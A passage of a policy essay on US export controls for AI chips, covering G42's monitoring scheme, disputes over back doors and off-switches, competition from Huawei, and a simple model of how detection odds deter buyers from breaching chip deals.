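Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state for economic affairs, said the approach could give American policymakers "unprecedented" confidence, according to The Circuit's *G42 unveils monitoring system to safeguard U.S.-made AI chips*. But in September, Avellar and Grunewald described the scheme as still under development. G42's announcement does not make clear whether American officials would see the data directly or receive reports that G42 prepared.

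### Back doors, sovereignty and other suppliers

In the summer of 2025, Chinese officials questioned Nvidia about whether the H20 contained back doors, hidden features that would let outsiders track or control it. Nvidia denied it, and no public evidence of a back door has appeared. The worry had some basis, because American lawmakers had introduced a bill in May to require location checks. The accusation was also convenient for Beijing, which was discouraging companies from buying the H20 anyway.

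Nvidia made a similar argument against American proposals for remote off-switches. "There is no such thing as a 'good' secret backdoor", the company said, because criminals could find it too (quoted in Export Compliance Daily, 2025). This argument is strong against a hidden off-switch but much weaker against a published location check that can't change anything on the chip, which is how Nvidia describes its own software. The Decoder, citing Reuters, reports that software experts think location checks are possible without compromising security.

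Some critics accept this but fear that location checks would lead to more intrusive controls. They also worry about customers' privacy. A law could limit what the checks collect, though a later Congress could change it.

Off-switches raise a harder problem of sovereignty. A country that buys chips with off-switches gives the US government the power to shut down its hospitals' software, and the June 2026 order on Anthropic's models has already shown what that might be like. Ansari reports proposals to require several countries' consent before anyone could disable a chip, but no one has designed such a system in detail. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, suggest open designs that foreign experts can inspect, or security parts made separately by rival blocs, so that each part would block a back door in the other. They also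 suggest testing a random sample of finished devices. If a maker slipped in 1,000 compromised devices, testing one in every 1,000 devices would have a 63% chance of catching at least one.

Such arrangements suit a treaty between governments that both want limits. China has no reason to help design a mechanism that keeps it from buying chips. For export controls, the buyers whose trust matters are in Malaysia, the Gulf or Europe, and many of them could probably accept a location check they could inspect.

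Buyers might also turn to other suppliers. Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), a column by a former congressman, compares the current bills with a 1998 law that put American commercial satellites under the same export rules as missiles. Foreign manufacturers responded by selling satellites without American parts, and the columnist now regrets voting for the law. He adds that Huawei shipped 572,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026, up from just over 300,000 a year earlier.

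Europe already had companies that could build satellites, but no country outside the United States and China has a close substitute for Nvidia's chips, and Huawei has few to spare. The Huawei figure covers sales inside China, where American licensing and Beijing's import restrictions explain the growth better than location checks, which don't exist yet. The satellite case is still a fair warning about the 2030s, when Huawei may have more chips to sell. But it is a stronger argument against heavy licensing than against a cheap location check, which might let BIS license more freely.

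### What checking changes in a negotiation

BIS already offers easier terms to some buyers that accept checks. Under its programme for approved data centres, exporters can ship under a general authorisation instead of applying for separate licences. In return, the buyer accepts a review, and its government may have to agree to on-site inspections (Capacity's *New rules could boost Nvidia's sales to China under strict oversight*). The data centre must also keep inventory logs and report twice a year. Tom's Hardware described a draft in March 2026 that would have set stricter requirements for larger orders, from simple procedures for up to 1,000 chips to possible inspections for 200,000 or more.

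Checks make cheating less attractive to a partner that wants future deliveries. In the earlier formula, a host that expects chips worth *V* every year values the rest of the deal at *V* × δ/(1 − δ). That is what it loses if Washington catches it and stops deliveries. If Washington notices a breach before the next delivery only with probability *c*, and otherwise never does, the expected loss is

$$c \times \frac{\delta}{1-\delta}V$$

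With δ at 0.9 and deliveries worth $1 billion a year, the future is worth $9 billion. At a 25% chance of detection, the host risks only $2.25 billion by cheating, so a breach worth $3 billion would pay. At 90% it risks $8.1 billion, and the same breach would be foolish. (This assumes that Washington acts on what it finds.)

BIS will have to decide whether to renew G42's approval before it expires on 6 April 2027. BIS opened its Megaspeed investigation in 2024 and listed the company in November 2026, so a similar investigation of G42 would finish long after that decision. Monthly chip counts would give officials evidence while they could still change the terms.

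Checks also help an honest partner answer a false accusation. Megaspeed says its business is lawful, but it had to hire a law firm to count its chips after it came under suspicion. If a partner with good records becomes less afraid of a sudden cut-off, and its δ rises from 0.8 to 0.9, the value of the deal's future rises from four years of deliveries to nine.

So far there is only modest evidence that accepting checks leads to better terms. G42 promised extensive monitoring and got a broad approval, but the war with Iran and the UAE's defence ties probably mattered more. Singapore has offered to help with inspections, but by early December it had only an agreement to keep talking. Other governments will probably judge whether openness is worthwhile by what G42 and Singapore get in return.
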